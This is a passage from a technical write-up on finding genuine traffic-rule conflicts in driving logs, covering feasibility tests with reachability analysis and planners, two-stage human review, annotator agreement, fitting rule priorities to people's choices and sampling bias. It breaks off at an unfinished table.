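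A conflict search should use only the moment of the takeover and what the human did next, because the predicted steps contain no further human choices. It must also infer which rules were involved, since the preference records only which action the human favoured.

Most corrections probably just fix clumsy movements. If an operator steers a robot arm around a glass it was about to knock over, the operator's path breaks no rules, so the robot simply made an error. But suppose a kitchen robot is holding a hot pan that is too heavy for it to hold for long, and someone is standing in front of the only heatproof mat. One house rule forbids putting hot pans on bare wood, and another forbids reaching across a person. If the robot starts to reach across and the operator makes it put the pan down on the wood, each path breaks a rule that the other keeps. That correction is worth reviewing if the log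 shows where the person was standing.

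## Testing whether the rules truly conflicted

A candidate counts as a rule conflict only if the driver had no way to keep every applicable rule. To test this, a searcher holds the recorded scene fixed, including its markings, signals and other road users, and checks every other path the vehicle could have driven. If even one path keeps all the applicable rules, the conflict was only apparent. Simple arithmetic is enough to check some scenes, but others need software. Each of the two main software methods can prove either that such a path exists or that none does, but not both.

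### Whether the car fits

Suppose a lane is 3.3 m wide and a double-parked truck blocks 2.5 m of it. The car behind is 1.9 m wide, and a clearance rule requires 0.5 m between it and the truck. The distance by which the car must cross the solid centre line is

blocked width + clearance + car width − lane width = 2.5 + 0.5 + 1.9 − 3.3 = 1.6 m

A position error of 20 cm can't change that result, but it could easily change the result for an obstacle that blocks about 0.9 m, where the formula gives zero.

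The clearance threshold matters even more. The table shows how far the car must cross the line with no clearance rule, with the 0.5 m rule and with the 1.25 m that Hajieghrary and colleagues require:

| Blocked width | No clearance rule | 0.5 m clearance | 1.25 m clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | Fits in the lane | Fits in the lane | 0.15 m |
| 1.2 m | Fits in the lane | 0.3 m | 1.05 m |
| 2.5 m | 1.1 m | 1.6 m | 2.35 m |

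With the strictest clearance threshold, a bin that sticks 0.3 m into the lane forces the car over the line, but few people would call that a conflict. A searcher should repeat the calculation with the loosest threshold a reasonable driver might use, and trust the candidates that still show a conflict. The truck case still does, because the car doesn't fit even with no clearance.

Small tolerances help in the same way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system that lets vehicles exceed the speed limit by 5 per cent, to match how police enforce it. Without such a tolerance, a driver who could obey the merging rules only by doing 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would appear to have to break one rule or the other.

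### How long the truck stays

The driver can also stop, which usually removes the conflict if no rule requires progress. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) tests eight rules in a simulated scene where a pedestrian has just stepped out of a parked car. The software found no trajectory that obeyed all eight. When it relaxed the minimum-speed rule, the car stopped behind the parked one and obeyed the other seven.

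In an older approach, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) treated reaching the destination as a fixed task and looked for the route that broke the other rules least. In a trial on a Singapore campus, their self-driving golf cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car. But their model of the vehicle travels at a constant speed, so it cannot wait for an obstacle to leave. This approach would therefore find a conflict behind a truck that was about to drive off, even if the vehicle could have waited without breaking any rules.

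A progress rule with a time limit is more realistic. With the 30-second limit from the earlier van example, and a clock that starts when the car stops, the verdicts are:

| What the log shows | Effect of waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truck leaves after 20 s | Keeps both rules | No conflict |
| Truck leaves after 45 s | Breaks the progress rule for 15 s | Conflict |
| Log ends after 20 s, truck still there | Has broken no rule yet | Undecided |
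| Log ends after 60 s, truck still there | Breaks the progress rule for at least 30 s | Conflict |

The verdict depends on whether the truck stays longer than the limit, so the length of the stay is worth recording alongside the verdict. Readers can then apply a different limit. For example, a 45-second stay creates a conflict under any limit shorter than 45 seconds.

A 20-second clip can't show this conflict, because even a car that stands still throughout has used only 20 of its 30 seconds. Software may still return a definite answer because of how it treats the end of a recording. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) follows a common convention that treats a rule that must always hold as kept after the recording ends. A wait that would have become too long 10 seconds later then counts as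 fully compliant.

The segments in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the logs in Argoverse 2 are therefore too short for this test unless the searcher can recover the longer drives they came from, including any waiting before the clip began.

Episodes in which the driver crosses are harder to confirm than those in which the driver waits, because the car leaves the truck behind and the car's log shows only the minimum time the truck stayed. Drone recordings don't have this problem, as long as the drone keeps filming the same street.

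The wording of the progress rule can also hide a conflict. If the rule forbids only standing still for more than 30 seconds, a driver who stops 10 m behind the truck could roll forward 1 m every 29 seconds and comply for nearly five minutes. A thorough search will find this loophole and report no conflict. The clock should therefore keep running until the car passes the obstacle or the obstacle leaves.

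### What the driver could have known

Suppose the driver crossed the line after 10 seconds and the truck left after 25. In hindsight, the driver could have followed both rules by waiting, so the conflict was only apparent. But the driver couldn't have known this at the time, and the truck's hazard lights and empty cab may have suggested a long stop.

The crossing is still evidence about the driver's priorities. A driver who expects a five-minute wait and crosses the line has put progress ahead of the rule against crossing, even if the truck moves sooner. This is close to what Rakow and colleagues call a believed conflict.

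It is therefore better to run the test twice, once with the full log and once with only what the driver could see at the time. In the second run, a lay-by hidden behind a bend does not count as an available alternative. If the two answers differ, the searcher should keep both, because the first determines whether the conflict was genuine and the second helps explain the driver's choice.

### Which rules are in conflict

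Finding that no option keeps every rule doesn't show which rules are responsible. A simple way to find out is to drop one rule at a time and repeat the test. If the truck stays for five minutes, the results are:

| Rule dropped | Is there now a compliant option? |
|---|---|
| Solid line | Yes, cross and pass the truck |
| Progress | Yes, wait behind the truck |
| 0.5 m clearance | No, the car still has to cross by 1.1 m |
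| Speed limit | No |

The solid-line rule and the progress rule conflict, because dropping either one removes the conflict. The clearance rule widens the crossing but doesn't cause it.

This check also identifies rules that no driver could have followed. If a log's progress rule requires the car to reach a parking space that another car already occupies, every trajectory breaks it. Dropping the solid-line rule doesn't make the progress rule possible to follow, so the episode is no evidence of how the driver ranks the two.

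### Written exceptions

Rule 129 of the British Highway Code usually makes the 1.6 m crossing lawful, but it requires the road to be clear, which needs a separate check. Suppose passing the truck keeps the car over the line for five seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 70 m in that time, so the road must be clear for at least that distance beyond the truck. If oncoming cars pass less than five seconds apart for the whole 30 seconds, the exception never applies and the conflict is genuine. A searcher who deletes every British candidate involving a stationary vehicle would lose these cases.

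The test should therefore include exceptions as extra lawful options, each with the conditions under which it applies. It makes sense to add them before running any compute-heavy software, since a missing exception causes the same mistake in every similar scene.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes necessity as a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. If a searcher encoded necessity as an exception, the test would discard swerves to avoid a child, which are some of the clearest evidence about priorities. It is better to leave necessity out of the test and note where a court might accept it.

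### Proving that no compliant trajectory exists

Reachability analysis calculates every state, meaning every combination of position, heading and speed, that a vehicle could be in at each moment. A conflict test based on it works like this:

1. Start from the vehicle's recorded state.
2. Add every state it could reach in the next fraction of a second by braking, accelerating or steering.
3. Remove the states that break a rule.
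4. Repeat until the episode ends or no states remain.

In the truck scene, the clearance rule requires the centre of the car to be at least 3.95 m from the kerb while the car is beside the truck. The solid-line rule requires it to be no more than 2.35 m from the kerb. No position beside the truck satisfies both rules, so all the compliant states lie behind it. After 30 seconds the progress rule excludes those states too. No compliant state remains, which proves that the rules conflict.

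Lin and colleagues use reachability analysis to repair a self-driving car's planned path when it would break a rule. Computing the exact set of drivable, compliant trajectories takes too long, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain all of them but may also contain some that the car couldn't drive. An empty set therefore shows that no drivable trajectory complies with the rules, at least within the model, but the set can also be non-empty when no such trajectory exists.

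A planner, which searches for one good trajectory, has the opposite strength:

| Method | Result | What it proves within the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Set is empty | The rules conflict |
| Reachability analysis | Set is not empty | Nothing |
| Planner | Finds a compliant trajectory | The rules do not conflict |
| Planner | Finds none | Nothing |

Using both methods leaves undecided only the episodes in which the set is not empty and the planner still finds no compliant trajectory.

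The proof from an empty set holds only if every approximation allows the car too much freedom, never too little. Vehicle shapes often break this condition. Xiao and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of equal discs, because discs make the distance calculations smoother. Each disc needs a radius of

√((width ÷ 2)² + (length ÷ (2 × number of discs))²)

Covering a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide with three discs requires a radius of 1.21 m for each disc. The software then treats the car as 2.42 m wide, about half a metre more than its real width, and would reject a 2.2 m gap that the car fits through. Using six discs reduces the width to 2.04 m. The extra width is a sensible margin when planning a safe drive, but in a conflict test it can make it look as though the car had to break a rule when it could have fit through a tight gap.

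Simplifying the rules can cause the same error. Lin and colleagues split each rule into the different ways of satisfying it. A car obeys their stop-line rule if it stays behind the line, is already past it, has no stop sign, has a traffic light that applies instead, or has stopped for long enough. The software picks the option that looks easiest and checks whether the car can drive it. If the car can't, the software rules that option out and tries another. When no options remain, it reports that no repair exists.

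To make this manageable, the method replaces "at every moment, A or B" with "A throughout, or B throughout". Lin and colleagues argue that this change rarely matters over a short planning period, and they loosen the rules again during the reachability step to limit its effect. It could matter more in a conflict test, because written exceptions take the "at every moment" form. A British driver must at every moment be inside the lane or lawfully passing a stationary vehicle. A driver who goes round a stationary truck is inside the lane, then passing, then inside the lane again, so a test that required one of them throughout would wrongly find a conflict.

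### Conflicts that the driver created

Lin and colleagues also define the "time to comply" as the latest moment, up to the violation, at which the vehicle could still have switched to a compliant trajectory. If there was no such moment, the value is minus infinity.

Suppose a driver can see the truck from 100 m away and passes an open side street 40 m before reaching it. If turning there would have satisfied the progress rule, the time to comply is the last moment the driver could have turned. The driver had no lawful option on reaching the truck, but only because of that earlier choice. If the clip begins after the side street, the calculation returns minus infinity and the conflict looks unavoidable. This is another reason to start clips before the obstacle comes into view.

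Finding the exact time to comply would mean checking too many possibilities. Lin and colleagues instead try a few standard manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration, full steering and holding a constant speed. Testing only these can make the last opportunity to comply look earlier than it was, or miss it altogether. For a conflict search, slower options such as turning off or pulling over are worth adding by hand.

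A conflict that the driver created can still show which rule the driver preferred once the conflict arose, but it needs a separate label because a driver who keeps creating such conflicts may have little respect for either rule.

### Relaxing rules from the lowest priority upwards

Minimum-violation planning looks for the least bad trajectory when no compliant one exists. Xiao and colleagues do this by relaxing rules in order of priority. They first sort the rules into levels and rank every pair of levels, so unlike some rulebooks, theirs leaves no gaps. With three levels, numbered from the lowest, the software makes up to eight attempts:

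relax nothing → 1 → 2 → 1 and 2 → 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 and 3 → all three

The procedure stops at the first attempt that produces a drivable trajectory. It then checks how far the trajectory breaks each relaxed rule, and removes from the list any rule the trajectory doesn't break. Each extra level doubles the possible number of attempts, so eight levels could require 256.

In the truck scene, suppose progress is level 1, the solid line is level 2 and clearance is level 3. The first attempt fails, and the second relaxes progress, so the car waits. If progress and the solid line swap levels, the first attempt still fails, but the second relaxes the solid-line rule, so the car crosses the line.

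The first attempt is therefore the actual conflict test. The rule the software outputs afterwards only reflects the ranking someone gave the software, so it isn't evidence of how people rank the rules. However, the software does produce a prediction for each possible ranking, which a searcher can compare with what the driver did.

In the scene with the parked car and the pedestrian, Xiao and colleagues ranked the minimum-speed rule lowest, so stopping was the best trajectory. They noted that this might not be desirable, relaxed lane keeping as well, and obtained a trajectory that passed the parked car, with violation scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. If engineers have doubts about their own ranking's result in a scene this simple, a searcher should be cautious about using that ranking to label thousands of episodes.

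Xiao and colleagues also use the method to pass or fail a given trajectory. A trajectory fails if the software can find a better one. This check should not replace the conflict test, because a driver who had no lawful option would still fail for crossing the line slightly further than necessary. Xiao and colleagues recognise that the method may fail too many trajectories and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

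The strict ranking can also favor a trajectory that seems worse. In another run of the same scene, the software rejected a trajectory that scored 0.025 on lane keeping and 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles. Its replacement removed the clearance breach but scored 0.742 on minimum speed. Many drivers would probably prefer the original, but the replacement ranks higher because even a tiny clearance breach outweighs any breach of minimum speed.

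### What newer planners find and miss

Newer planners compare trajectories lexicographically, using lower-priority rules only to break ties on higher ones. The usual "preemptive" method minimises violations of the top rule, holds that result fixed, and then moves to the next rule. These planners can miss good trajectories, so their failures are weak evidence that the rules conflicted.

In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) compared the preemptive method with one that considers all the rules together and gradually reduces the weight of the less important ones. They used 150 recorded Waymo scenarios in which the original path had kept the three most important of five rules, so a trajectory that kept those three certainly existed. The two methods tied in 117 scenarios, but in two of the others the preemptive planner left the road and stopped.

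They then built 15 versions of a scene in which a car cuts in ahead and brakes for a traffic jam. The planner could stay behind and be late, or change lanes and break a lane-keeping rule ranked below arriving on time. The preemptive planner stayed behind in all 15 versions, although the ranking favoured changing lanes. The new method changed lanes in 14 and gave the better result in 13. Another stationary car occupied the destination, so no trajectory could satisfy the arrival rule. The experiment therefore tests how well planners follow a ranking, but not whether they can recognise a genuine conflict.

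Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use an example close to the truck scene. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules rank avoiding a collision above making progress, and progress above staying in the lane. Their method rounds each violation to a whole number and combines the results into a single score, here 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane:

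| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Makes similar progress but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The multipliers are large enough that no amount of lane violation can outweigh one level of progress. Rounding can change which of two rule-breaking trajectories ranks higher, but it can't hide a conflict, because even the smallest violation rounds up to 1. A combined score of zero therefore means the trajectory satisfies every rule.

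Halder and colleagues' planner averaged 0.38 seconds across 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules. The preemptive method found no feasible solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest, it averaged 4.9 seconds and produced nearly the same results as the planner. Its failures came from its search, which discards every sampled trajectory that doesn't match the results already fixed for higher-priority rules. Anyone who counted these failures as rule conflicts would have labelled about half the scenarios wrongly or without evidence.

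The faster planner also tests only a sample of trajectories. In 10,000 simple problems with known answers, its score averaged only 0.26 per cent above the best possible, but the reported figures imply that it missed the best answer in at least 8 per cent of them. More computing time can help. In one simulation by Reyes Castro and colleagues, the best route found after 15 seconds of computing crossed a solid line twice, while the best found after about 300 seconds crossed it only once. A searcher should therefore give a planner extra time before accepting that it can't find a compliant trajectory.

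Short planning periods are a bigger obstacle. Halder and colleagues plan 3 seconds ahead, and Penlington and colleagues plan 4 seconds ahead. Neither period is long enough to test a 30-second waiting limit unless the software tracks how long the car has already waited. Halder and colleagues report that computing time grows in proportion to the planning period, so a 30-second plan would take about 4 seconds to compute. Testing 1,000 candidates would then take just over an hour, although longer plans would probably also need more samples.

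Halder and colleagues list three reasons why a compliant trajectory may not exist: other road users break the rules, the software's rules are too strict, or its assumptions are wrong. Only the first describes the truck scene, while the other two are faults in the test. A planner's output looks the same in all three cases.

### Other road users who don't react

Testing an alternative path requires an assumption about what everyone else would have done. Penlington and colleagues replay other people's recorded movements, which is the easiest choice, but those people were reacting to what the driver actually did and might have moved differently if the driver had taken another path.

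Suppose the driver crosses the line after five seconds and the car behind rolls forward into the empty space. When the software tests waiting instead, the car behind repeats its recorded movement and hits the waiting car. The software records a collision, rules out waiting, and may report a conflict that didn't exist. In one of Penlington and colleagues' cut-in tests, the car that cut in pushed the planner's car onto the hard shoulder. A real driver cutting in might have braked or steered away.

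Predicting the movements instead can create false conflicts. Halder and colleagues assume that every other road user keeps a constant velocity, so they predict that a stationary truck will never move. If the truck fills a lane beside a solid line, this prediction creates a conflict between the rule against crossing the line and a timed progress rule, even if the truck actually drives off after 10 seconds.

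Replay works best for a quick first check. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) uses it to label alternatives in logs of simulated driving. The software keeps the expert driver's path but makes the car stop, slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. It rejects any version that collides with the replayed traffic, and also rejects holding speed or accelerating near a red light or stop sign. The remaining choices form an "admissible set" of safe and legal decisions. Zhang and colleagues applied this automatic process to nearly 250,000 frames.

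A non-empty set means the driver probably had a safe option, although the software checks only a few traffic rules. An empty set is much weaker evidence that there was no safe option, because the software never tries a different path. If the driver steered over a solid line, every version of the drive that goes far enough along that path also crosses it, even if there was room to pass inside the lane.

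For the full test, a searcher can ignore collisions in which a replayed car hits the tested car from behind, then repeat the run with simulated drivers who brake and give way. These simulated drivers can give way too readily. If oncoming cars always stop for the tested car when it is on their side of the road, the British exception for a clear road will seem to apply when it doesn't. A verdict is most reliable when it is the same in both runs, and human reviewers should see the episodes where it changes.

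## Having people judge the candidates

Errors in the map, the tracking or the list of rules can make the feasibility test wrong, so people should check each candidate before anyone counts it as a confirmed conflict. Reviewers can notice what software often misses, such as an officer's wave or someone unloading a truck. But they also make mistakes, and knowing what the driver did can change how they see the options. Reviewers therefore need to answer questions in a fixed order, with the driver's choice hidden at first.

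### A review in two stages

In the first stage, reviewers watch the episode up to a point before the driver commits to an action. They have all the camera views, a map with the lane markings, the signal states, and the rules with their written exceptions. They don't see the software's verdict, because many would simply agree with it. They record their answers, then watch the rest of the clip and answer two more questions.

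| Stage | Question | Possible answer for the double-parked truck |
|---|---|---|
| Choice hidden | Which rules applied? | Solid line, progress, clearance from the truck |
| Choice hidden | Which options, if any, kept all of them? | None; the gap is too narrow, there is no side street, and the truck's driver has just started unloading |
| Whole clip | Which rule gave way? | Solid line |
| Whole clip | Was the choice deliberate? | Probably; the driver stopped, indicated and waited for a clear road |

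The first stage should end at the same point for every driver, such as 20 m before the truck. If it ran until each driver acted, judges could tell from a long clip that the driver had waited.

Reviewers should also write down what they can see before they judge it. In *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark of everyday first-person scenes, annotators began with 5 to 10 observable facts and avoided words such as "rude". This matters because people label the same thing differently when asked about a fact than when asked about a broken rule (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, *Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023). A reviewer who thinks a crossing was sensible might agree that the tyres crossed the line but deny that the driver broke the rule. The four questions don't cover whether the driver was right, which needs a separate question, preferably for different reviewers.

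### Why reviewers judge the options first

People tend to rate a decision more highly if it turned out well. Baron and Hershey showed this in a 1988 experiment, which *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* revisits. Reviewers would probably judge a driver who crossed the line and met an oncoming car more harshly than one who took the same risk and met nobody.

*Investigators are human too*, a study of healthcare incidents, is closer to a conflict review. Participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. The severity of the outcome didn't affect how avoidable they thought an incident was, but they rated all the incidents fairly avoidable, about 4 out of 5. The paper suggests that hindsight may explain these high ratings. Whether a driver had a compliant option is also a question about avoidability, so reviewers who know the ending may see lawful options that the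 driver could not have seen.

Knowing the driver's action could also have the opposite effect and make the action look necessary. Huang and colleagues instruct the model that drafts their labels to interpret the scene in a way that makes sense of the car's path when the images or traffic signals seem to contradict it. Human experts then correct unsupported labels, and Huang and colleagues note that the results explain behaviour without recovering a driver's intentions. In a conflict search, the same instruction would be circular, because the model would give every careless crossing a reason why the driver had to cross.

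### Two judgements and a rule for disagreements

Two people should judge each candidate separately. In Huang and colleagues' review, a second expert audits the first one's labels, which catches slips but makes it easy for the second expert to accept a plausible mistake.

Asking reviewers to list the compliant options works better than asking for a yes or no. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable combination of speed and lane action for scenes with an obstacle. All three lists matched exactly in 78.5 per cent of 1,768 samples. The other 380 needed a further decision, but even one extra option on one list counted as a disagreement.

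Most such differences don't matter in a conflict search. If one reviewer lists a side street and the other lists a lay-by, they agree that the driver had a lawful way out. The disagreement is serious only if exactly one list is empty. A third person should then check whether the driver could have taken the listed option.

If the third person can't decide, the episode should stay in the data with the label "unresolved". Dataset builders usually remove such cases. *DriveCritic* (2025), a set of 5,730 pairs of driving paths, left out pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. *DriveJudge* (2026) found many ambiguous pairs still in that set and removed them too. In one of those pairs, the only difference was that one car crept forward while the other stood still.

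Removing unresolved cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear right answers, but it can distort a study of priorities. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 cases where the driver crossed the line and 20 where the driver waited, but can't settle another 20, and the driver waited in all of those. Without the unresolved cases, 75 per cent of drivers crossed. With them, the figure is 60 per cent. Reporting both figures is safer.

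### How often people agree

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) provide the most detailed evidence on how people compare imperfect driving, in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios and scored each drive against 14 rules. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4 per cent broke none. Sixty-five annotators, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience, watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and chose the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

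Helou and colleagues measure agreement on a pair as

agreement = |votes for A − votes for B| ÷ total votes

A 10–4 split gives a score of 0.43. About 45 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, so more than nine in ten annotators chose the same drive. About 19 per cent scored 0.4 or less, which means the losing drive got at least three votes in ten.

The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference 84.1 per cent of the time. Two annotators would agree with each other less often. If each matches the aggregate 84 per cent of the time and their disagreements with it are independent, they agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73 per cent, of cases. The true figure is probably a little higher, because most disagreements with the aggregate will be on cases where the choice is close.

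These numbers are only a rough guide to a conflict review. The annotators said only which drive they preferred, not whether the driver had a lawful option. The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the lane rule counted every crossing of a lane boundary, even a legal one. The animation didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, which lowered the quality of the judgements. Helou and colleagues recommend asking future annotators to comment on each choice, which would also help a conflict review.

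One pair of drives resembles the choice beside the truck. In the first drive, the car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the second, it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second, although the researchers had ranked staying on the correct side above clearance in their rulebook. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring very small breaches of a higher-ranked rule, with a threshold learned from such data.

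### Fitting a priority order to people's choices

Chang and colleagues tested the rulebook from their ScenicRules benchmark on the same comparisons, and it matched the aggregate preference in 80.9 per cent of them. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to normal variation between people. That is partly right, but it can't explain all of the disagreement. Helou and colleagues' own rulebook, which used a small decision tree to settle ties, was right on only 57 per cent of the most divisive pairs, but it was also wrong on 13 per cent of the pairs with the strongest agreement.

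The ScenicRules rulebook sorts its rules into groups and ranks the groups. An algorithm can then adjust the ranking to fit people's choices:

1. Count how many comparisons the current order gets right.
2. Try swapping each pair of groups and count again.
3. Keep the swap that gives the largest improvement.
4. Repeat until no swap helps.

Suppose three groups are ranked with road rules (R) first, clearance (C) second, and predictable driving (P) third. People make 12 comparisons, each between two groups. They favour R over C in 3 of 4, R over P in 2 of 3, and P over C in 4 of 5.

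| Order | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| R, C, P (starting order) | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| C, R, P | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| P, C, R | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| R, P, C | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |

The algorithm swaps C and P. No further swap improves on 9, so it stops there.

Chang and colleagues found a real case of this swap in a scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car. The original order favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think the annotators preferred this because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance.

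When they fitted a separate order to each scenario, always keeping the most safety-critical rules on top, the match rose to 86.0 per cent. This supports the idea that priorities depend on the situation, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Each scenario has only about 18 comparisons, so a rise of 5 percentage points is less than one extra match per scenario. The algorithm can also choose from 24 orders of the remaining four groups, and some will fit better by chance. For example, if two orders differ on four comparisons and people's choices on those four are equally likely to go either way, the alternative has a 5 in 16 chance of matching more of them than the original.

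Chang and colleagues report no test of the fitted orders on comparisons that the algorithm had not used. A fair test would set aside some drives in each scenario rather than only some pairs, because the same drive appears in several pairs. Another option is to fit one order to a class of scenes, such as all those with a blocked lane, and test it on new streets.

The comparison also leaves out the progress rule because of limitations in the dataset, so it can't show how people rank progress against lane keeping, the main question in the truck scene.

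### What a confirmed episode shows

Even if reviewers agree that the truck left no lawful option, the driver may have crossed the line for several reasons. The log can contain clues:

| Explanation | Clue |
|---|---|
| Priority for progress | The driver slows, indicates and waits for a clear road |
| Mistake | The driver looks away and drifts over the line |
| Impatience | The driver crosses almost at once and cuts other corners on the same trip |
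| Local custom | Most drivers on the street cross there, even when the lane is free |

Impatience is hard to distinguish from a decision to put progress above a rule. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues said that drivers know the rules but weigh the risk of breaking them against being late. A driver who crosses the line after 3 seconds and one who crosses after a minute both put progress above the rule, but they differ in how much delay they will accept. Reviewers should therefore record how long the driver waited instead of guessing the driver's mood.

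They should also record who created the problem. If a pedestrian walks up to a moving car, the log shows a breach of the clearance rule, but the driver may not have chosen to get that close. Counting this breach as a choice would make drivers seem to care less about pedestrians than they do. In the truck scene, the driver chooses to cross, but observers may be more forgiving because the truck's driver parked badly.

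### What drivers do and what observers approve

Suryana and colleagues separated these two questions when they analysed their interviews about the slow cyclist and the double yellow lines. They recorded both what the experts thought the car should do and what they predicted would happen. Some experts expected the car to obey the lines and the person inside to take over and overtake the cyclist. One expert argued that automated cars should follow the law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, such as at some roundabouts.

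People who reuse the labels can easily lose this distinction. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on the cyclist scene and treated overtaking as the correct answer, on the grounds that a clear majority of experts recommended it. The published interview answers only weakly support that claim, because the question was what road users would do next, and only some experts volunteered what the car should do.

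*DriveCritic* provides more direct evidence of approval. Its annotators chose between a human driver's path that left the lane and made good progress, and an alternative that stayed in the lane but made less progress. They preferred the human path in most pairs. This suggests that observers often accept leaving a lane to make progress, although it doesn't show that they would accept crossing a solid line.

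The right label depends on what it is for:

| Purpose | Label |
|---|---|
| Predicting what nearby drivers will do | The recorded choice, including mistakes and habits |
| Learning how drivers rank rules | The recorded choice in confirmed, deliberate conflicts |
| Deciding how an automated car should behave | Observers' approval, together with legal advice |
| Finding rules that may need an exception | Conflicts in which most drivers break the same rule and observers approve |

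### Reviewer error when conflicts are rare

Reviewers' errors, like those of search software, do the most damage when few candidates are genuine. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 candidates are genuine conflicts. A reviewer has 95 per cent sensitivity, which means accepting 95 per cent of the genuine ones, and 95 per cent specificity, which means rejecting 95 per cent of the rest. The reviewer accepts 95 of the 100 genuine conflicts, but also 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of accepted episodes that are genuine is

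95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 16 per cent

A second reviewer helps, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

| Review of 10,000 candidates | Genuine, accepted | Not genuine, accepted | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1% genuine | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two must accept, unrelated errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two must accept, the second repeats a fifth of the first's false acceptances | 90 | 99 | 48% |
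| One reviewer, 20% genuine | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

The two reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes, because a side street that the clip doesn't show is hidden from both. The last row shows why the feasibility test should come before human review. If the test removes enough false candidates to raise the share of genuine ones from 1 to 20 per cent, even a single reviewer produces a fairly clean set.

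Reviewers' accuracy can also change when their target is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, drivers also notice road hazards less often when they are rare, and the effect is hard to reduce. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work in which people instead became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer, and notes that feedback on their answers can influence whether they become more or less willing.

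Reviewers may therefore be less accurate on real candidates than they were on a training set with equal numbers of conflicts and non-conflicts. A searcher can check by mixing clips with known answers into the normal queue, while keeping conflicts rare. The check needs many clips, because even a reviewer who correctly rejects all of 60 known non-conflicts could still have a true false-acceptance rate as high as 5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent requires correctly rejecting about 300 known non-conflicts in a row.

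## Measuring what the search misses and how it distorts the sample

Reviewers, however accurate, can judge only the episodes the search finds. Missed episodes do little harm to a study of priorities if the search misses drivers who crossed the line and drivers who waited at the same rate. The rates usually differ, because most searches are better at finding drivers who do something than drivers who sit still.

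### Where a conflict can get lost

A rule conflict beside a double-parked truck can be lost at eight points between the road and a published dataset. The table shows how each loss would most likely change the apparent ranking of the solid-line rule against the progress rule.

| Point of loss | What goes missing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and weather | Places and conditions where the fleet never drives | Either way, depending on local habits |
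| Early avoidance | Drivers who see the truck and turn off | Line looks weaker, because drivers willing to cross have less reason to turn off |
| Cautious professional or automated driving | The choices of ordinary, hurried drivers | Line looks stronger |
| Sensors | Light states, gestures, line types | Line looks weaker if lawful crossings look like violations |
| Search method | Drivers who waited, if the search looks for crossings | Line looks weaker |
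| Clip cutting | Waits that last longer than the clip | Line looks weaker |
| Review | Waits that reviewers can't settle | Line looks weaker |
| Public release | Whatever the publisher's selection leaves out | Usually weaker, if the publisher looks for movement |

Most of these losses push the same way, so a searcher can't count on them to cancel out.

The effect of geography is the hardest to predict. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main public datasets come mostly from Singapore and a few American and European cities. They may not include any city where drivers routinely go around parked trucks.

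Missing sensor data can distort the result, and so can the method used to fill it in. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7 per cent of traffic-light states were missing or unknown. Some of the recorded states were also wrong, and 15.7 per cent of vehicles in the original data appeared to run a red light. Their software infers each light's state from how vehicles move, which reduced that rate to 2.9 per cent.

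The corrected figure is much more believable, but it doesn't independently prove that the correction is accurate, because the method assumes that most vehicles obey the lights. If an officer waves a queue through on red, the software will probably relabel the light as green because several cars set off together. The red-light rule then looks too weak in the original data and too strong in the corrected data. A searcher should run the test on both versions and treat any episode whose result changes as uncertain.

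### How a search for violations weakens the broken rule

Suppose 200 drivers each meet a truck that fills the lane for several minutes. Eighty cross the solid line and 120 wait beyond the limit in the progress rule, so 40 per cent put progress first. Four searches of the same log would give these results:

| Search | Crossings found | Waits found | Apparent share who cross |
|---|---|---|---|
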